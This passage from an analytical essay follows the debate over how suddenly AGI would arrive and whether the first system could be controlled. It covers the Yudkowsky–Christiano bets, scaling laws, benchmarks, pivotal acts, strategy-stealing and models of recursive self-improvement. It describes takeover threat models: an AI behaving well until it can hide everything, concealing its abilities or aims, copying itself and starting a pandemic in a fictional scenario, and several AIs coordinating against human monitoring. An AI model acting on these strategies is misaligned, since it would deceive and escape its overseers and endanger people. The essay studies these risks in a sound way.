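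Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Yudkowsky saw a sharp break in the trend. Christiano thought the jump was equal to only a few years of progress and had happened because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had set the records. When they discussed it again six days later, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. If Christiano was right, such jumps should become rarer as AI attracts more money.

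### Why trend lines might miss the change

Readers of the debate took up a similar question about language models. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well models predict text. The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered that nobody could have predicted from this measure which score would make a model useful, and that a small improvement could separate a toy from a valuable tool. Yudkowsky called the appeal to smooth trends a "shell game", in which people point to a steady line and then promise steady progress in abilities with no known relation to it.

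Yudkowsky also thought that something like Bostrom's treacherous turn could break a trend. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing still has reason to behave, but that reason disappears once it is certain it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour. The AI might also have concealed its earlier abilities.

Christiano offered to make predictions on any measure Yudkowsky preferred, including the money people paid for AI and the jobs it did. This was a reasonable challenge, but it did not fully answer Gwern, because developers can use a smooth curve to predict next year's score without knowing which score is dangerous.

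### Why they found few bets

Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly agreed about the near future. Christiano expected trends to continue until they transformed the world. Yudkowsky expected many of them to continue until something ended the world. When two people give an event the same probability, its occurrence can't favour either of them. Yudkowsky also couldn't collect on a bet about the event that would most clearly prove him right, because it would leave nobody alive.

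On other questions his predictions were too broad to bet against. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. Christiano suggested that income from Codex might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Coding assistants grew much faster. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. Christiano underestimated the speed, but as he expected, coding assistants had existed and improved for years before then.

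He was also wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia. He expected competitors to erode its high prices, and he expected its shares to lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. Over the next four years Nvidia's shares rose far more than TSMC's. This matters because Christiano's argument assumes that heavy investment will stop any one firm from staying far ahead.

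Christiano objected that Yudkowsky could not count later surprises as victories if he had not predicted them. Yudkowsky thought the gradualists should make the predictions, because they were the ones claiming to know how orderly the future would be. Neither man was certain of his own position, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 they found a clear disagreement over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. Christiano first put the chance at under 4 percent by the end of 2025. He raised it after going through ten past contests, because he could imagine a machine winning gold in two of them and thought four more were "tough but possible".

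Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the final probabilities of an AI winning gold as under 8 percent for himself and over 16 percent for Yudkowsky. He gave only 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's should double, because he had given it twice the probability. If none did, Christiano's relative credibility should rise by a factor of only about 1.1 (92 percent divided by 84 percent).

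Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five problems within the time limit and scored 35 points. The contest's coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI's model worked without tools or internet access, and *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the approach was not specific to the task. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

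The medals were weaker evidence of new ability than they appeared. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used the American team coach's difficulty scale, on which the hardest problems score 50. The two models solved the five problems that year rated 25 or less and failed the sixth, which was rated 50. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five, including one rated 40 in the 2024 contest. Epoch AI concluded that the main advance was in reliability, since each model had one attempt at each problem and left no gaps in its proofs.

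The best results rose again a year later. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a perfect score by a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company. *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that a Huawei system also achieved one.

| Contest | Best AI score out of 42 | Systems |
|---|---|---|
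| 2024 | 28 | Specialised Google DeepMind systems, which needed experts to translate the problems and up to three days of computing |
| 2025 | 35 | Language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, working in ordinary language within the time limit |
| 2026 | 42 | Systems from RedNote and Huawei |

The best score rose by one problem's worth of points each year. The steady rise is partly luck, because the contests vary in difficulty, but the gold medal had a clear forerunner. Christiano misjudged how soon the medal would come, which is a different error from expecting smooth progress when progress in fact jumps.

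He had also said in advance that gold would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that effort and engineering limited progress more than the steady growth of models did. He would change his mind less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, as later happened. He warned that the bet revealed little about how smooth progress would be in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

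### Smooth losses and abrupt abilities

Language models allow a more direct test, because developers can train one design at many sizes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They found that when developers use computing power efficiently, loss follows

*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>,

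where *C* is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent anywhere on the curve. Some of the trends in the paper held over a range of more than ten million to one.

Particular abilities looked much less regular. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. In tests of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This was the pattern Gwern had described, in which a model's loss falls smoothly but its usefulness rises suddenly.

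Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) gave a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and a test gives credit only if all ten digits are right, so the chance of success is *p*<sup>10</sup>. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99, this chance goes from 0.1 percent to 11, 60 and 90 percent. Steady improvement in the skill therefore looks like a jump in the test score.

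They checked this on GPT-3 models by measuring how far each answer was from the correct one, and the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures that give no credit for near misses. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

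This explains many of the jumps, but some still matter in practice. A cyberattack that needs a hundred correct steps is an all-or-nothing task. An AI that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, and cannot recover from mistakes, completes the attack about 5 percent of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9 percent, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. People who record only completed attacks would have much less warning of this change than people who track single steps.

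The choice of measure may not explain every case either. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even on measures that give partial credit. Developers can therefore forecast loss well and still be surprised by what a model can do.

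### Benchmarks up to 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The group rates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, assuming that a model's score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. It reports that the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

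In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the earlier trend and five points higher than the previous record. At 14 points a year, five points take about four months, so the discontinuity would be only about four months even if no time had passed since the previous record. AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more. About a week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record. Progress on the index has therefore been fast and fairly smooth, with close rivals at the top.

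A single test can give a very different impression. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

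Steady progress could produce this result. If ability rises at a constant rate and the score follows an S-shaped logistic curve, a score that climbs from 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months goes from 20 to 80 percent in less than six months. Anyone who noticed only the first and last scores would see a sudden jump.

The index is also limited as evidence about how AGI would arrive. Averaging many tests smooths out jumps in any one of them, and none of the tests measures whether an AI could overpower its opponents. Even if the score rises at a constant rate, the consequences may not. Progress can also speed up without a jump, as METR, an independent evaluator, found at Anthropic in 2026.

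### Byrnes's route to a sudden arrival

All these trends describe systems that people already know how to build. In a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger suggested that there might be an undiscovered algorithm that could reason about science as well as a person without huge amounts of computing power. He did not see how the fact that innovations are usually small could settle whether such an algorithm exists.

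Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain to make AI safer, developed a similar idea in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He thinks the human brain contains a fairly simple, general learning method that AI researchers have not yet found. Humans invented language, mathematics and technology with no teacher to copy, and Byrnes doubts that language models can make such open-ended discoveries by themselves. He expects AGI to come from a brain-like method instead.

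Byrnes thinks such a method would give little warning because it would not rely on imitation. A language model learns from human writing, so even a crude one can produce something useful. A system that has to work everything out for itself is useless until its learning method works well, and by then, he argues, it is already most of the way to superintelligence. He guesses that the remaining work might take zero to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* implies millions.

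He also expects the method to need little computing power, since a brain learns from far less data than a language model and runs on far less hardware than a data centre. A small team could then build the first version, and anyone with more chips could quickly run many fast copies. Self-improvement could add to the speed, but the argument does not depend on it.

If Byrnes is right, Christiano's second premise fails, because a slightly worse version of the decisive system would be worth almost nothing. Developers would have little chance to practise on such a version, and control methods designed for language models might not carry over. Better scores from language models would give no warning either, since the new system would not be on their trend line.

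Byrnes's doubts about language models are harder to maintain after the events of 2026. Models that solve nearly every problem in a research-level mathematics set do more than repeat what people have written. Mathematics offers unusually clear feedback, so this doesn't prove they can make discoveries equally well in every field. But if language models reach AGI first, a brain-like system would enter a world that already had very capable AI. It might still cause a jump, but from AGI to something stronger.

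The history of technology is also evidence against Byrnes's view. Christiano pointed out that new methods usually start out worse than existing ones and need years of work to catch up, during which other people notice and invest. This pattern is weaker for software, because a team can quickly turn an idea into a working program, and a dangerous prototype would need no customers or regulatory approval. But Byrnes's estimate of at most 30 person-years is a guess. Researchers had published the basic method for training neural networks by 1986, and it took decades of engineering and faster hardware to make them widely useful. The hardware exists now, which may shorten the delay for the next method, but the engineering could still take far longer than he expects.

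Learning also takes time. A person needs about 20 years to become a competent adult. An AI that learned in the same way but a hundred times faster would need about ten weeks, and its developers could watch it go through something like childhood. That would be a short warning, and it would help only if they recognised what they were seeing. Developers could also shorten this period by using more chips or a faster learning method.

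Automated research makes a secret breakthrough by a small team less likely, because companies running thousands of AI researchers could search for new learning methods far more thoroughly than a few people. A company that found Byrnes's method would probably already have strong AI, which it could use to study the new system and guard against it. But the company could also develop the method much faster than a small team, which would leave less time for that work.

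## Must the first system be controllable? The argument of 2021 to 2025

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent most of their 2021 conversations on how suddenly AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky made his fullest case that the first system must be controllable in *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. He argued that some level of AI ability is enough to kill everyone, and that developers can test their methods only on systems below that level. He also argued that nobody can repair a failure above it, and that other developers will reach the same level within months or years. Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

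Yudkowsky sets a low standard for alignment. He would accept an AGI that carried out one decisive task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he says, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they would need many attempts, and he expects them to get only one.

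### The dangerous level

Yudkowsky describes the dangerous level of capability by what a system could do. It might design self-replicating molecular machines and pay someone to assemble the first ones. It might break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or manipulate the people it talks to. In his usual scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a microscopic factory. He offers this scenario as a minimum and expects a real superintelligence to find something better.

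Christiano agreed that people would have little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm. But he thought such a system would not appear in a world like today's. By the time an AI could use molecular machines to defeat humanity, earlier AIs would have either killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human research.

An AI that hid its abilities could break this sequence. Christiano doubted that an AI could hide them for long, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and training would weed out systems that held back. This is a good reason to expect visible progress in ability, but it is less reassuring about a system that shows its abilities and hides only its aims.

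He did not expect the danger to build up slowly, however, and thought an AI takeover might well look like an abrupt coup. He guessed that less than a year would separate a world where AI only does research from one where it controls everything, including armed robots.

### Methods tested only below that level

Developers align a model by letting it act, judging the results and adjusting it. They cannot do this with actions that would kill them if the model were misaligned. The alignment they achieve in safe conditions therefore has to carry over to dangerous ones, and Yudkowsky expects that it won't.

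One reason is that some faults may appear late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this is around the middle alignment problem to appear, about half of the others will appear only after AI has started to deceive people. Other problems may not arise until an AI can see that it would win a conflict with its creators. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory. To succeed, they would have to foresee all the important ones, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked on much stronger systems.

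Yudkowsky also expects many faults to appear at once if a system's abilities grow rapidly. Evolution selected humans for leaving offspring, and for most of their history their desires served that purpose fairly well. Then technology advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards, and people began to use contraception.

Christiano mainly objected that Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accepted the first claim but rejected the second. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, and they could set standards for understanding a model's internal workings and test whether they met them. He was more worried that nothing would force companies to do this work, because they could build valuable products without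 it. He concluded that having a single critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

He argued that researchers can study deception before it becomes lethal. Solving it would let them see the problems it would otherwise hide and work on them. Those problems make no difference if researchers fail to solve deception, because people lose anyway.

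Christiano also denied that alignment would have to survive one huge jump in capability, because developers keep training their systems as the systems improve. If ability rises tenfold over a hundred rounds of training, each round adds only about 2.3 percent. This weakens the comparison with evolution, which had no engineer making corrections along the way. Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison. He thought humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might fail far beyond it.

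They also disagreed about how much AI could help with alignment. Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky argued that people could not check the important results, because an AI whose plans they fully understood would be too weak to solve the problem. Christiano answered that checking an idea is much easier than producing it in almost every field. That is clearly true of mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but there is no comparable way to check whether a proposal for aligning a superintelligence would work.

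Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, proposes trial and error as a strategy for early AGI. It suggests that even if developers cannot solve alignment, they can learn to catch and fix misalignment. They would give top priority to safeguards that let them correct course, like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The strategy suits systems that are capable enough to show realistic faults but too weak to defeat the safeguards. It also needs tests that a misaligned system can't recognise as tests, the difficulty Bostrom raised with his treacherous turn.

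### A failure that nobody can repair

Yudkowsky returned to the third step in 2026, in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, with the example of the Viking 1 lander. NASA's engineers could not reach the lander on Mars, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut off the radio link they needed to correct the mistake. They never regained contact. A shutdown system for AI could fail in the same way if the AI disabled it or an update broke it.

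He also rejected the reply that many AI failures would be survivable. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, developers could recover from hundreds of small failures and still have only one chance at the whole transition to superintelligence.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks described the problem as a series of risks. Each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and work with weaker systems can lower that probability. The series ends either in catastrophe or when people can hand over to AIs that will manage the remaining steps safely.

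If there are ten levels, each with a 5 percent risk, the total risk is 40 percent. If lessons from each level halve the risk at the next, the total falls to about 10 percent. But if those lessons do not apply to the last level, and that level has an 80 percent risk, the total is over 80 percent however well the earlier ones went. So Marks and Yudkowsky can agree that there is a critical try and still reach very different conclusions.

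### Rivals and the pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues that a cautious developer who keeps its AI too weak to be dangerous does not stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later. He guesses that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it. An agreement among the largest developers would only delay this, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and smaller groups would catch up.

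He thinks the time limit and the single try would each be a grave threat even without the other. Developers could experiment on the full-strength system if they had unlimited safe attempts, or prepare for as long as they needed if they had unlimited time, but he expects them to have neither.

This is why Yudkowsky thinks the owners of a controllable first system must also use it to stop everyone else from building an uncontrolled one. He calls this a pivotal act. His standard example is an AGI that burns all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI. He says he does not recommend this. He uses it as a mild overestimate of the power required, because he thinks every real candidate for a pivotal act is too far outside acceptable politics to discuss.

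The need for a pivotal act makes the control problem harder. Yudkowsky argues that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could perform one. If a safe method existed, people could probably use it already, without AGI. The first AGI would therefore have to work near its full strength, on a task it had never performed, while people tried to stop it. Its developers could not let it practise destroying the world's GPUs through repeated failed attempts, because people would notice the first failure.

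Christiano thought the whole idea was misguided, because many smaller contributions could add up. Aligned AI could speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate the danger of unaligned AI. It could also use up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow. For example, if controlled AIs had already fixed most weaknesses in computer security, an escaped system would have fewer machines to take over.

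Christiano also objected on political grounds, arguing that a company strong enough to restrict powerful computers everywhere could impose any other policy too, and that governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how forcefully they would respond. International regulation would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano still gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival overall.

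The researcher Andrew Critch had already attacked the idea in April 2022, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. Critch (2022) reconstructs the reasoning as follows. Misaligned AGI could cause human extinction. If the first group with safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch largely accepts the premises but says the conclusion does not follow, because the group doesn't have to act alone. It will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and it can show these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

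Critch also argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Competitors who learn of it have reason to fear for their property and safety, so they race harder and take more risks. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would count as a rise in enmity. The company would also have to hire people willing to attack outsiders, and these people might come to distrust one another as the team grew. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them.

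Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI spreading across the internet, but he does not want AGI developers to plan or build them. One commenter objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts usually know that the United Nations would be a better choice, but they do not expect to persuade it to act. The main disagreement is probably about whether governments can be persuaded to act, more than about AI.

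In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed an alternative in which many states and companies could each make part of a large change, so that no single actor imposed it. His example was a much more secure internet, with devices in many countries that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and that someone would have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused to take part.

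Yudkowsky is right that a shared process also needs enforcement, but what the first AGI has to be able to do depends on who does the enforcing. If governments can restrain other developers, the leading developer needs a system it can control, but not one that can overpower the rest of the world.

### Controlled AIs against uncontrolled ones

The case for a pivotal act also assumes that an uncontrolled AI could defeat a world that already had many controlled ones. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines a reason to doubt this, which is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-term future, people with a similar share of the world's resources could do as well. Under this assumption, if people with controlled AIs start with 90 percent of the resources and an uncontrolled AI starts with 10 percent, the uncontrolled AI should end up with roughly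 10 percent of the influence. Christiano means flexible influence, which is power that people can use later, when they have worked out what they want.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

Real conflicts may not allow this kind of copying. People may not understand an AI's strategy well enough to use it, and an AI that waits for human approval may be slower than one that doesn't. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds that developers can more easily build AIs for goals that are easy to check, such as making money, than for goals that are hard to check, such as improving people's lives. Simple goals are also easier to coordinate around.

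Threats are another problem. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai describes a small game in which the first player surrenders even though both players have the same kinds of move. The players value the outcomes as follows.

| Result | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same three choices, but pressing now gives B the 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

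If A passes, B would press, because a 60 percent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and an even chance of 3 is worth only 1.5. Passing is therefore worth 60 percent of 2 to A, or 1.2. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. It does so because it can accept B's victory and cares more about avoiding a disaster.

If B's victory would mean extinction for A, which A values at 0, A's best choice is instead to press at once. This creates a 40 percent chance that both lose. Equal options therefore do not guarantee a safe balance if either side can destroy what both are competing for.

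The assumption also applies only if people already have AIs of similar ability under their control. They might if AGI arrived gradually. If the first AGI was uncontrolled and jumped far ahead of every other system, people would have no comparable system with which to copy its strategy.

### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the current ones, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that engineers understand little about the modern AIs they train. Training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wants things, and what it comes to want may differ from what its developers intended. Kraus (2025) reviews this reasoning in detail in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

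The chapter "A Cursed Problem" compares alignment with space probes and nuclear reactors, as Yudkowsky has done elsewhere, and with computer security. A secure computer system has to withstand an intelligent opponent looking for any weakness, and in alignment that opponent could be the AI itself. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence, rather than asking a developer to perform a pivotal act. Governments would be responsible for stopping rivals, as Critch had wanted, but they would act before anyone has AGI.

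Kraus thinks the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable overcomes, such as security at AI companies and biology laboratories.

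Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and no meaningful AI regulation exists. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects AI of causing the pandemic. Kraus thinks that job losses, deepfake scams and other visible disruptions could easily alarm the public before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book's online supplement that humanity is not good at responding to shocks. Kraus says that assessing this claim would take a book of its own.

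Other reviewers questioned the book's clarity and confidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but much less coherent, with premises that are never fully explained. *Contra Collier on IABIED* calls that review disappointing and prefers critics who considered the larger picture. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised the book, and in an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant argued that nobody could be more than 90 percent confident that a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves at least a 10 percent risk of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book claims a far higher risk than that, and that he wants to slow the intelligence explosion. A reader can therefore doubt that doom is nearly certain and still think developers are going too fast.

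### Sudden arrival or an irreversible threshold

Kraus's most important objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain why they expect a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. Kraus suspects they assume a sharp jump in intelligence, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Without such a jump, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

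Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden jump. In a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that people can learn from their failures before the threshold, but that after it "failure kills the observer". Even if the transition is gradual, methods must work both before and after it. He is right that the argument, as he states it, requires an irreversible threshold but not sudden arrival.

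But suddenness affects how likely the methods are to fail. If AGI arrives in one large jump, the first dangerous system may differ in design, abilities and opportunities from anything its developers have tested. If progress is gradual, the last safe system and the first dangerous one may be almost identical, except that the second could win. That difference would matter a great deal if the system had been waiting for a chance to win, but much less if its fault did not depend on whether it could. If AGI arrives gradually, Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends more on one danger, that a system will behave well only while it is weak.

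The time available matters too. In the comments on *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, one reader estimated that three years of work on near-human AGI would cut the chance of an AI takeover by about two-thirds. Another doubted that anyone could forecast such a period well and wondered whether working towards a pause would be better. Christiano thought AI would probably take years, but possibly only months, to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. Even a gradual arrival might therefore not allow three years for this work.

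### Which system counts as the first

If AGI arrives gradually, there may be no clear first AGI, and each company may run thousands of copies of its model and update it every few weeks. Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* avoids this problem by defining critical tries in terms of what AIs are in a position to do. It distinguishes four situations in which AIs would have a decisive strategic advantage over people.

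| Situation | What would lead to disaster | How people might avoid the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Several AIs could take over by working together | They all agree to try | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and prevent them from coordinating |
| Several AIs could disempower people by seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating | They all do so within a short period | Very difficult, because blocking communication between them is not enough |
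| Several AIs could do this over a longer period | They do so one after another, and people fail to correct it | Notice and contain each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over. It would be harder to prevent a group of AIs from having that ability, because people may need powerful AIs to defend against other powerful AIs. If systems B, C and D are all that can restrain system A, the four together may be able to defeat everyone else. They would still need to coordinate, which close monitoring might prevent. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to cooperate with one another and leave humans out, because each could examine the others' code and rely on their promises in a way that people could not.

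AIs might turn on people at the same time even without coordinating. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once, or that one AI's attempt could encourage others to join in.

Copies make this more likely because they share faults. Suppose a takeover requires ten AIs to act together, and each model has a 10 percent chance of being hostile. If all ten are copies of one model, the chance that they are all hostile is 10 percent. If they are ten models whose faults are independent, the chance that at least one is hostile rises to 65 percent, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Real models would fall between these two cases, since developers use similar methods and data.

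A commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that the first critical try could mean several events: the whole project of handing safety research over to AI, the first moment when existing AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the launch of the superintelligence that those AIs later build. These events would involve different systems and might come at different times, and people might not recognise any of them as it happened. Carlsmith adds that surviving the first critical try would not end the danger, because developers could then build a more powerful AI that also had to be safe.

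## Models of AI research that speeds itself up, 2023 to 2026

The faster AI can improve AI, the less time developers would have to study each system before a more powerful one arrived. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked both sides of the debate about this speed to write down their return curves, but nobody had the numbers. In 2023 researchers began to estimate them using equations from the economics of innovation.

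### Davidson's compute-centred model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out his model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. This measure avoids a weakness of Christiano's test, which uses world output and so also depends on how fast businesses and regulators adapt.

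In Davidson's model, AI's abilities rise continuously with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all jobs than to do the first fifth of them, and on how fast effective compute grows. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly its recent rate, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI doubles the rate of growth halfway across, it takes three years.

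Davidson's model included rising spending on computing power and this kind of feedback, with AI gradually taking over research on chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own figures.

AGI arrives gradually in this model because Davidson assumed that AI's abilities grow smoothly, so AI that can do a fifth of all jobs has to come first. He therefore estimated how short a gradual takeoff could be, but his result can't show whether takeoff would be gradual.

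### When software progress accelerates

A better chip usually takes years of manufacturing and construction to reach researchers, but a company can put a better AI system to work almost at once. Researchers therefore built several later models that hold computing hardware fixed to test whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that it could, and Davidson and Houlden extended that analysis in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

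The condition follows from *r*, the returns to research effort. If *S* is software efficiency and *E* is cumulative research effort, then

*S* ∝ *E*<sup>*r*</sup>.

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *E* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the one before. But if AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is therefore

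2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>.

This is less than 1, and progress accelerates, exactly when *r* is above 1.

| *r* | Work needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 4.4 months |
| 1 | 2 times | Equal | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 25 months |

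At an *r* of 1.5, the formula allows infinitely many doublings in just under five months. Real software would hit some limit first, but it could improve enormously before then.

The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. In practice they may duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for each other. Economists allow for this with the equation

d*S*/d*t* = *a* *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> *S*<sup>1−*β*</sup>,

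where *a* is a constant, *L* is the number of researchers, *λ* is lower when more of their work overlaps, and *β* is higher when new ideas get harder to find faster. If *L* grows in proportion to *S*, the growth rate of software is proportional to *S*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. It rises if *λ* is greater than *β*, and *r* is the ratio *λ*/*β*. The threshold is still 1, but each doubling now takes 2<sup>*λ*(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, which also allow for limited computing power for experiments, put 0.3 in place of *λ*. At an *r* of 1.5, each doubling then takes 93 percent as long as the last instead of 79 percent. Two models can therefore agree that progress will accelerate and still disagree greatly about how fast.

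### Estimates of *r*

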